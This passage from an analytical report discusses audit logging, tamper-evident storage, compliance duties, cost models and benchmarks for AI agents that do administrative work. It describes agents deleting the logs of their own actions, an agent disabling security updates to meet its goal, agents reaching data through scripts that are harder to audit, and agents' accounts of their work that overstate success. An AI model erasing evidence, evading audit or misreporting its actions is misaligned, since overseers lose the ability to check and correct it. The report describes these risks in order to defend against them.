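Salesforce records calls from its hosted MCP servers in its ordinary API log, where administrators can find them by filtering for the client category `SALESFORCE_HOSTED_MCP`. Salesforce says the log's fields include the user, client application, IP address, object type, API operation, time, status code and request ID. The log has no separate fields for the tool's parameters, the agent's version, the approver or the values before and after a change.

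For the permission change, this log could show that the administrator's account made an MCP call at 14:32 through a particular application. An investigator would need Salesforce's Setup Audit Trail, a separate list of configuration changes, to see what changed. Only the gateway's log could show the policy decision and the approval.

The application's name identifies the agent only if the company registers a separate application for each agent. If the gateway is the only registered client, Salesforce will record the gateway's name for every agent. This prevents agents from connecting to Salesforce directly, but it makes the company more dependent on the gateway's log to tell which agent acted.

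The filter also misses some agent activity. Salesforce has separate categories for its own Agentforce agents and for external applications. If a company runs its own MCP server on the ordinary API, the agent's calls will presumably appear under external applications, alongside those from the billing export.

Matching Salesforce's log to the gateway's may take manual work. Salesforce's request ID links events within one Salesforce transaction and is different from the host's trace ID. Unless the gateway can obtain and store the request ID, an investigator has to match entries by user, object and time. This is easy for one permission change in an afternoon but hard if the agent made 50 changes in a minute.

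The log also arrives too late to stop an attack. Salesforce's *Using Event Monitoring* explains that daily files are unavailable for at least a day after an event, and that Salesforce may take up to three days to create a log file. Nobody can edit these files, but customers can delete them. An agent that inherits the right to delete them from an administrator may be able to delete the evidence of its own actions.

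### Protecting the log

Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate gives an example of how an agent could delete logs without any technical attack. A company lets an agent install security patches and gives it broad permission to write files. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

The six agencies' guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and that the system hold any request to delete audit records until a person has reviewed it. The gateway and the target system can write the entries instead, so the agent can't remove true entries or add false ones. The right to delete logs should also belong to an account that has no part in making changes. In October's attack on LiteLLM, the attacker used a third engineer's account to delete records of the malicious release.

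Append-only storage accepts new records but refuses to change or delete old ones until a set date. A hash chain works differently. It lets a company detect a change but does not prevent one. VeriWeave computes

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *R*ᵢ)

where *R*ᵢ is the latest record, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and ‖ means joining the two. Suppose someone edits the example record so that sales operations appears to have received only read access. The record's hash no longer matches the stored one. If the attacker replaces that hash too, the next one fails to match, and so on to the end of the chain.

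An attacker who controls the whole log can edit a record and recompute every hash after it. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues therefore say that the latest hash, or an earlier checkpoint, needs protection outside the log. If the logging program sends its latest hash to a separate system at the start of every hour, an attacker who breaks in at 14:40 can rewrite the records made since 14:00, but any change to an older record will show up. The program can also sign the hashes with a secret key, although this helps only if the attacker can't get the key.

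Neither append-only storage nor a hash chain can reveal that the software never recorded an action in the first place.

### The Copilot logging gap

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and documents. In July 2025, Korman, a researcher at the security company Pistachio, reported to Microsoft that Copilot could use a file without the file appearing in the audit record. Anyone checking who had read a confidential document could have missed someone who read it through Copilot. Korman thought the omission could happen by accident.

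Microsoft fixed the problem on 17 August and rated it "important", according to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion*. On 22 August, Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft 365, confirmed in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) that the records again included details of the SharePoint files Copilot had used.

Microsoft did not list the flaw in the public vulnerability register, and told Korman on 14 August that it had no plans to inform customers. Pistachio warned that organisations that had used Copilot before 18 August might have incomplete logs. The gap may have existed since at least August 2024. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, described the logging errors at the Black Hat security conference that month.

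A second gap directly involved administrative actions. Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, did not log certain changes to agents' sharing, authentication, logging and publication settings from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. Microsoft restored logging by 5 October, but Datadog later found that two of the four affected event types were again missing from some logs. Datadog sells monitoring software, though in both cases the researchers reported the gap to Microsoft, which changed its product.

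A company can look for gaps by making a harmless change at a known time and checking that the record appears with every expected field. It should repeat the test after software updates, since Datadog's finding suggests that a repaired log can fail again. It can also compare the gateway's counts with the application's. If the gateway forwarded 40 successful permission changes in a week and Salesforce recorded 39, one record is missing. If Salesforce recorded 41, somebody made a change by another route.

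### The agent's explanation is weaker evidence

The explanations that the PocketOS and Replit agents gave after their deletions are weak evidence of why they acted, because a model asked for its reasons generates new text from the conversation so far rather than retrieving a stored reason. Text the agent wrote before the action is somewhat better evidence, because the agent couldn't have adapted it to the outcome, but it may still leave out what influenced the model. Wang similarly notes that OpenTelemetry records can show the steps an agent took but not the model's private reasoning.

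The company should store the agent's explanation, along with the time the agent wrote it, separately from the record of the action. The explanation is useful mainly for checking against that record. If the agent reports that it gave sales operations access to one field but Salesforce recorded a general right to customise, the company should trust the Salesforce record and investigate. The six agencies recommend comparing agents' reports with system logs in this way, preferably using several independent monitoring systems.

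To explain a gateway's decision, VeriWeave stores the rules that matched and the reasons it accepted or rejected each piece of evidence, so nobody has to ask a language model to reconstruct the decision.

A record of what the agent read is also better evidence of why it acted than the agent's own explanation. If the model received the stranger's comment, the company can repeat the task in a sandbox with and without the comment. Each version needs several runs because, as the agencies note, an agent may act differently on identical prompts. If the agent tries to create an administrator account only when the comment is present, the comment is the likely cause.

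### Storage, privacy and secrets

The structured records take up little space. At 300 administrative actions a day and about 1 kilobyte per record, a year's records would total roughly 110 megabytes. The text the model reads takes up much more. If each action comes from a separate task that calls the model 20 times and sends it 200 kilobytes of text each time, that text would total 4 megabytes per task and almost 440 gigabytes a year. The host resends the earlier messages with every call, so storing each message only once would save most of the space.

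Searching so much text is probably a bigger problem than storing it. The six agencies describe these logs as often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes useful signals hard to extract. A reviewer can start with a short record of each action that links to the full text.

The full text may also contain customers' personal details or an employee's private questions, so OpenTelemetry makes recording instructions and messages optional. *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) explains that in Purview, Microsoft's compliance suite, an investigator may see the user, time, application and files but not the prompt. The text appears only if the company has chosen to collect it and the investigator has a separate permission to read it.

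A company has to decide before an incident whether to keep the text of requests, because it can't recover text it never stored. For an agent that only changes configuration, keeping the text seems worthwhile, since the requests are mostly about fields and permissions. It is harder to justify for a general assistant that staff also ask about their health or pay.

The people who read the logs need monitoring too. Redmond (2026) reports in *New Audit Events Capture User Access to Purview Solutions* that Microsoft has added two audit events that track who opens Purview's tools.

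Logs can also expose secrets, as LiteLLM's did, so the gateway should record a token's ID instead of the token. Trace fields need similar care, especially `baggage`, which can carry extra information to every system that handles the call, including outside vendors' systems.

Privacy law may require a company to delete personal data, and deleting it would break a hash chain that includes it. One solution is to store the data elsewhere and put in the chain only a hash computed from the data and a random value. The company can later delete the data and the random value without changing any hash in the chain.

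### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications to the system, and monitor its operation. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation using the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period.

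None of these articles requires a set of fields like the one in the example record. Article 12 gives a specific list only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data.

Companies have more time to comply with the EU AI Act than it originally allowed. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues note that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed parts of the Act's timetable. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

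Most administrative agents will probably fall outside these duties. Deleting a customer field or changing who can edit discounts is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list covers hiring, promotion and dismissal, credit checks on individuals, safety components of critical infrastructure, and assigning work based on people's behaviour or personal traits. An agent that routes ServiceNow requests by topic would therefore be outside the list, but one that assigns jobs to technicians based on their behaviour at work could be high-risk.

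An agent that is not itself a high-risk system can also change one. For example, it might edit the rules that a recruitment tool uses to rank applicants. The logging duties apply to the recruitment tool, but a record of the agent's edit would help establish whether someone had substantially modified the tool.

### What financial auditors look for

For many companies, financial auditors are likely to ask about an agent's changes before any AI regulator does. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and requires auditors of the larger ones to test them. Discount limits affect revenue, so auditors may want to know who can change those limits.

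An auditor typically picks a sample from a list of the year's changes and asks for evidence about each one, including the original request, any test results, the approval, and proof that the approver did not make the change. US standards require the auditor to check that information from the company is accurate and complete. A list from the gateway would leave out any change that bypassed it, so the list should come from Salesforce, with the gateway's records as supporting evidence.

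An audit covering a full year needs records from the whole year, so the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short. The auditor may also ask who can edit the gateway's policies, change the agent's setup or delete the logs, since any of these people could weaken the control.

The example record would probably fail this kind of audit, even though every field is filled in, because the administrator appears as both the user and the approver. If the company treats access to discount limits as a financial control, the approval field needs a second person's name.

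## How much convenience the controls cost

When the approval field requires a second person's name, the administrator has to wait for that person. Other controls add setup work or review time, or cause some requests to be refused. If the controls are too inconvenient, administrators will probably go back to pasting tokens into their agents.

### The Legacy Tier request by four routes

The table compares the routes for a company that uses only one of them. The times, in minutes, are invented and exclude setup. The administrator uses her ordinary account, and the field turns out to be unused.

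| | Direct integration | Vendor-hosted server | Gateway | Change pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup work | Minutes, to create and paste a token | About an hour, to switch on the server and register the client | Days or weeks, to write policies and close direct routes | Weeks, to build the sandbox, tests and apply process |
| Waiting time | Seconds | Seconds, plus a confirmation | Seconds for the permission change, hours for the deletion | A day for the permission change, about a month for the deletion |
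| Human minutes | 1 | 2 | 12 | 45 |
| Tasks wrongly blocked | Almost none | Those the server has no tool for | Those the rules forget or forbid by mistake | Few, but bulk data work and urgent repairs fit badly |
| Greatest possible damage | Anything the token allows | Anything she may do through the connected servers | Anything the policy allows, or every connected system if an attacker controls the gateway | Any change a reviewer accepts, or everything the apply process can reach if an attacker controls it |
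| Ease of reversal | Field restorable for 15 days, permissions reset by hand | The same | The same, with the old permissions on record if the gateway looked them up | Easiest, because the values stay in place until the last stage |
| Quality of record | The token's account | User and client application | User, agent, parameters, decision and approver | Proposal, list of differences, reviewer and applied plan |

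The hosted server is only slightly less convenient for the administrator than pasting in a token, and it leaves a better record. She has little reason to paste in a token if the vendor offers a hosted server with the tools she needs.

The month's wait in the last column comes mainly from staging the deletion so that the end-of-month jobs can run first. A careful administrator deleting the field by hand would wait just as long.

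### A simple cost model

The value of an arrangement over a month is roughly

*B* = *w*(*S* − *R* − *K*) − *C* − *pL*

The agent saves *S* staff hours, people spend *R* hours on review, and wrong refusals lead to *K* hours of rework. A staff hour costs *w*. The running cost *C* includes a monthly share of the setup cost. The agent makes *p* more harmful errors a month than people would have made themselves, and the average loss from each error is *L*.

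All the figures in this example are invented. The company's agents handle 600 administrative tasks a month and save ten minutes on each, so *S* is 100 hours. A staff hour costs $60.

| | Direct | Hosted server | Gateway | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review, *R* | 0 hours | 4 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours |
| Rework, *K* | 0 hours | 1 hour | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| Running cost, *C* | $0 | $100 | $400 | $400 |
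| Harmful errors a month, *p* | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.012 |

If the average loss is $5,000, the gateway is worth 60 × (100 − 10 − 5) − 400 − 0.06 × 5,000 = $4,400 a month. The same calculation for other losses gives these monthly values, with the best in each row in bold:

| Average loss, *L* | Direct | Hosted server | Gateway | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | **$5,700** | $5,420 | $4,640 | $1,988 |
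| $5,000 | $4,500 | **$4,700** | $4,400 | $1,940 |
| $30,000 | −$3,000 | $200 | **$2,900** | $1,640 |
| $100,000 | −$24,000 | −$12,400 | −$1,300 | **$800** |

The average loss per harmful error at which two routes break even is the difference in their values before losses divided by the difference in their error rates. Before losses, the gateway is worth $2,700 more than the pipeline, but it lets through 0.048 more harmful errors a month. The pipeline is therefore better once the average loss exceeds $2,700 ÷ 0.048 = $56,250.

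A company can measure most of these inputs within a few weeks, but not *p*, because at the pipeline's rate of 0.012 errors a month it would wait about seven years on average to see a single error. It should therefore try several values of *p* and check whether the preferred route changes.

The model also uses averages, which can mislead if one error could ruin the company. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of losing $50 million adds only $50 to the expected loss, but a small company may still want to make that action impossible.

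### What reversibility is worth

The loss from an error depends partly on whether the company can undo it:

*L* = *a* + *qD*

Here *a* is the cost of the disruption and repair, *q* is the chance that the company can't recover what it lost, and *D* is the value of what it would lose for good. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wrong deletion costs $1,500 in disruption and repair and the data is worth $200,000. With tested backups, *q* might be 2 per cent, so *L* is $5,500 and the hosted server is the best route. If the backups are unreliable, *q* might be 50 per cent, which raises *L* to $101,500, and the company needs the pipeline.

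The backups would raise the value of the best arrangement from $782 to $4,610 a month. A company in this position should probably fix its backups before it hires more reviewers. Railway's 48-hour delay on deleting volumes has a similar effect and doesn't slow down any other action. Neither measure helps once an outsider has copied customer data, because *q* is then close to 1.

### Agents on business tasks with rules

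The model assumes that agents finish the tasks they start, but they often don't. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), by three Salesforce researchers, tested 16 agent systems on 555 tasks in areas such as retail, customer support and IT service. Every task starts with a fresh set of invented records, and a language model plays the user. The agent succeeds only if it passes every check for the task. The checks can cover its tool calls and their order, its reply, and the state of the records afterwards.

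The best system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, completed 83.60 per cent of the tasks, and the two weakest completed 64.32 per cent. On the 66 IT service tasks, which are probably the closest to administration, scores ranged from 69.7 to 95.5 per cent.

For 165 of the tasks, the checks include something the agent must not do, such as changing a protected record. Across all 16 systems, these tasks produced 2,640 trials:

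| Result | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Completed the task and broke no rule | 66.8% |
| Broke no rule but failed the task | 24.4% |
| Broke a rule | 8.8% |

Nearly three-quarters of the failures therefore involved no rule violation. The agent typically left out a required step or got it wrong, which a stricter gateway would not fix. The 8.8 per cent of trials that broke a rule include some in which the tool rejected the forbidden call, so not all of them would have caused harm. But an agent that does nothing breaks no rules, so not all of the other 91.2 per cent showed good judgement.

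The systems completed 82.1 per cent of the tasks without prohibitions, 15 points more than for tasks with them. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much the rules affected completion.

Banerjee and colleagues found that checking only the agent's reply overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points for the four systems they examined this way. In one case, an agent charged a customer $15.50 twice. Only the check on the final records caught the error, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. If administrative agents fail in the same way, an administrator who trusts the agent's report would miss about one failure in every ten tasks. A control that compares the system before and after a change could therefore save work as well as prevent harm.

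Success also varied between rounds. Gemini 3.8 Flash had an average success rate of 85.53 per cent over three rounds, but it completed only 78.20 per cent of the tasks in all three.

EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark from ServiceNow's researchers, is closer to administration. Its IT service tasks include managing changes and users, according to *StarHarness* (2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) describes an environment with 512 tools and 164 database tables. Database queries check whether the agent reached the goal, followed policy and avoided side effects. Claude Fable 5 has the best score, 51.1 per cent, on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*. The test is easier than the same work in a company because it gives agents the right tools for each task instead of making them search through all 512.

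Defects in the benchmark may have caused some of the failures. *Learning by Doing* (2026) found that the benchmark's policy requires an agent to fill in who opened each new incident, but the server had no such field, so an agent that obeyed the policy could not create the incident. The researchers added the field, excluded 24 other tasks with known defects and removed checks that an agent following the policy could not pass. A company can make the same mistake if it writes a rule without checking that people and agents can follow it in the software.

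Earlier benchmarks are less useful here. *World of Workflows* (2026) describes ST-WebAgentBench (2024) as extending tests of web agents from task completion to safety and trustworthiness. It also notes that CRMArena-Pro (2025) allows only read operations. CRMArena-Pro therefore can't test whether agents damage a company's settings, though it did score whether they refused to reveal confidential information.

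### Failures caused by the tool list

To distinguish the failures a control causes from the agent's own, researchers have to run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the control. Ma and Schmid did this for SecureClaw and found that it lowered task completion by about nine percentage points.

ServiceNow researchers ran a similar comparison for lists of permitted tools. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, used 729 tasks on three systems: ServiceNow, the software-development platform GitLab and the business-management system ERPNext. One agent had a ready-made set of MCP tools, each for a particular operation. Another had a single general tool that could send any request to the system's API, with the login attached automatically. The results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 were as follows:

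| System | Ready-made tools | Success with them | Cost per task | Success with the general tool | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 11.5% | $0.76 | 72.6% | $0.17 |
| GitLab | 81 | 45.2% | $0.48 | 80.8% | $0.17 |
| ERPNext | 7 | 55.6% | $0.14 | 68.1% | $0.11 |

On ServiceNow, the agent with the general tool failed about 27 per cent of the tasks, which is a rough measure of the agent's own limits. Using the ready-made tools instead raised the failure rate by another 61 percentage points. No suitable tool existed for 210 of the 330 tasks, including ordering from the service catalogue and working on problem records.

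Missing tools explain only part of the difference. On the 120 ServiceNow tasks that the ready-made tools could handle in principle, the agent using them completed 24.2 per cent, while an agent that wrote its own API requests in a terminal completed 75.8 per cent. Bechard and colleagues explain that a tool for creating an incident might accept only a few fields, while the API accepts dozens. ERPNext's seven tools did comparatively well because they could read, create and update any type of record.

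An approved list that is too narrow would have the same effect on the agent as these tool sets, though nobody designed them as security controls. The tool sets came from open-source projects rather than the vendors, so the results don't show how well vendor-hosted servers work. The tasks were also fairly simple, and most needed only a few API calls.

A narrow tool list doesn't always stop the agent from reaching data that its tools can't read, either. In 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent reached such data by creating a script inside ServiceNow and running it there. The script was harder to audit than an ordinary tool call. A company that shortens the tool list should remove any tool that can run code and make sure the remaining tools cover the work.

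The general tool can also work with a gateway. Bechard and colleagues suggest one, a proxy that holds the credential, allows only approved requests and logs them, but they didn't test it. A gateway rule could let the agent read any table through this tool but block every deletion. This works well if the API's address identifies the table and the operation, but it would be harder with an API like Railway's.

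This suggests using a broad tool with rules on its parameters for ordinary work. Narrow tools are still better for a few dangerous actions, such as deleting a field, where the company wants a built-in check.

### What long tool lists cost

The host sends the model a description of every available tool, usually with each call to the model. Providers charge for this text by the token, which here means a fragment of text rather than a credential. As an invented example, suppose each description takes 200 tokens, a task needs 20 calls to the model and a million tokens cost $3:

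| Tools on the list | Tokens per call to the model | Cost of descriptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 600 | $0.04 |
| 83 | 16,600 | $1.00 |
| 512 | 102,400 | $6.14 |

Real costs are often lower because many providers charge less for text they have recently processed. Some hosts also let the agent search for tools and load only the descriptions it needs.

The ServiceNow comparison fits this pattern, since the agent with 83 tools cost more than four times as much per task as the agent with one. But it doesn't isolate the cost of the descriptions, because failed attempts may also add to the cost when an agent lacks the right tool. Bechard and colleagues expect the problem to be worse on platforms with hundreds or thousands of operations, but they didn't test agents with more than 83 tools.

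A gateway that hides unneeded tools can recover part of its running cost, but the saving is small compared with the cost of staff time. In CRM-Agent-Bench, Claude Opus 5 cost about 34 cents per task and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 3 cents. At $60 an hour, one minute of staff review costs a dollar.

### Whether the user's permissions are enough

Salesforce argues that an agent with its user's permissions fits the company's existing governance "without extra configuration". This position takes the least work to adopt, and it seems right for most staff. Salesforce also offers restricted servers and custom tools, so it doesn't claim that these permissions are the only control a company needs.

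The argument is much weaker for administrators. In the cost model, the hosted server is the best choice only when the average loss is between about $3,300 and $7,500, and an administrator's account can cause far larger losses. Salesforce's own researchers found a rule violation in 8.8 per cent of the trials that included prohibitions. User permissions could have stopped only the violations that involved actions the user wasn't allowed to take.

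### The case for a central control point

Okta argues that a company should check the agent, the user and the policy when each tool call runs. Okta and AWS both sell products that do this, but the six government agencies also recommend a central policy decision point that checks identity and authorisation for every request.

Pan and Hou also want a separate limit on what each tool may do, rather than giving an agent the same permissions as its user. They built a system that applies such limits.

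A company that uses Okta's gateway still has to write the policies, deal with wrong refusals and close the direct routes to the target system. Okta leaves out this work when it presents the gateway as almost free of inconvenience because neither the agent's code nor the target system has to change. Okta also goes too far in saying that traditional gateways, unlike its own, can't identify individual users. AgentCore Gateway and agentgateway can both use the claims in a caller's token.

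For administrative work, the argument for a gateway is strongest where the important choice appears in the call, as with the discount-limit permission. It is weaker for the Legacy Tier deletion, where the danger comes from the billing export. A central gateway also adds a risk, as the LiteLLM break-ins showed.

### The six agencies' advice

Government agencies take the most cautious position. Cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The guidance, published by the Australian Signals Directorate, says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access.

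The guidance groups the risks under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Several of its examples involve administration. In one, which involves no attacker, an agent told to keep a system running achieves that goal by disabling security updates, which require a restart.

Most of the advice applies familiar security practice to agents. Companies should fit agents into their existing security framework, define who is accountable for them, and begin with a small set of tasks. They should expand an agent's access only as evaluations support it, and reduce it after failures. Privileged actions need temporary credentials, and an agent that is uncertain should stop and ask a person. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent. If sales operations changes discount limits every week, an ordinary form with an approval step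 might work better.

Read literally, the restriction to low-risk tasks rules out most administrative actions. An agent could look for uses of the Legacy Tier field, but not delete it or change who can set discounts. Yet the same document recommends human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, which would be unnecessary if agents never did such work. The agencies don't explain how the two fit together. The most workable reading is that an agent may prepare a high-risk change but must not carry it out without human approval.

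The agencies wrote for governments and operators of critical infrastructure as well as ordinary companies, which partly explains their caution. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. They don't estimate how much efficiency organisations would lose.

### Splitting the work between routes

The cost model can give a rough estimate. Suppose 540 of the company's 600 monthly tasks are easy to undo, with an average loss of $1,000 per harmful error. The other 60 are hard to undo, with an average loss of $100,000. The remaining invented numbers stay the same, and every task on a given route has the same review time and error rate.

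| Arrangement | Staff hours saved | Running cost | Expected loss | Monthly value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted server for everything | 95 | $100 | $1,962 | $3,638 |
| Gateway for everything | 85 | $400 | $654 | $4,046 |
| Hosted server for the 540, people do the 60 by hand | 85.5 | $100 | $162 | $4,868 |
| Hosted server for the 540, new pipeline for the 60 | 89.5 | $500 | $282 | $4,588 |
| Hosted server for the 540, existing pipeline for the 60 | 89.5 | $100 | $282 | $4,988 |

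Splitting the work is better than sending everything by one route, because the company reviews only the work where an error would be expensive. The company keeps 85 to 90 of the 100 hours.

The agencies' restriction, which leaves the 60 hard tasks to people, also does well in this example. It is worth only $120 a month less than using an existing pipeline, and $280 a month more than building a new one. The agent saves ten minutes on each hard task, but the pipeline adds six, so the net saving is four minutes. A company with only a few risky changes a month therefore gains little from automating them. If each change took someone two hours by hand, the pipeline would easily pay for itself.

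The split works only if hard tasks stay off the fast route. Each hard task that takes the fast route saves $5.50 in review time but adds $28 in expected loss. The hosted connection therefore must not have permission to make the hard changes. It could, for example, use a second Salesforce account with fewer permissions.

For the Legacy Tier request, the agent could look for references through a read-only connection without approval. The permission change could go through a gateway, which would check that it applies to one field and one team, then hold it for approval. Sales operations would probably have its new access the same day. The deletion would go through the pipeline and take a month, but that delay matters less than it appears to in the first table, because nobody is waiting for the unused field to be deleted.

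Pan and Hou describe a way to make the faster routes safer without adding reviewers. After a change, their tools reread the affected records and compare them with the user's request. If the permission change gave sales operations more than access to one field, the mismatch would show up within seconds, while it was still easy to reverse.

As the agents build up a record, the company may want to move more actions to a faster route, in line with the agencies' advice on gradual deployment, but the record has to be long. If *n* reviewed tasks produce no harmful error, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 2,000, the direct route's rate in the example, it would need 6,000 tasks without a harmful error. That would take about 11 months for the easy tasks, at 540 a month, and more than eight years for the hard ones,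 at 60 a month. A new model or a change to the agent's instructions could also make the earlier results a poor guide.
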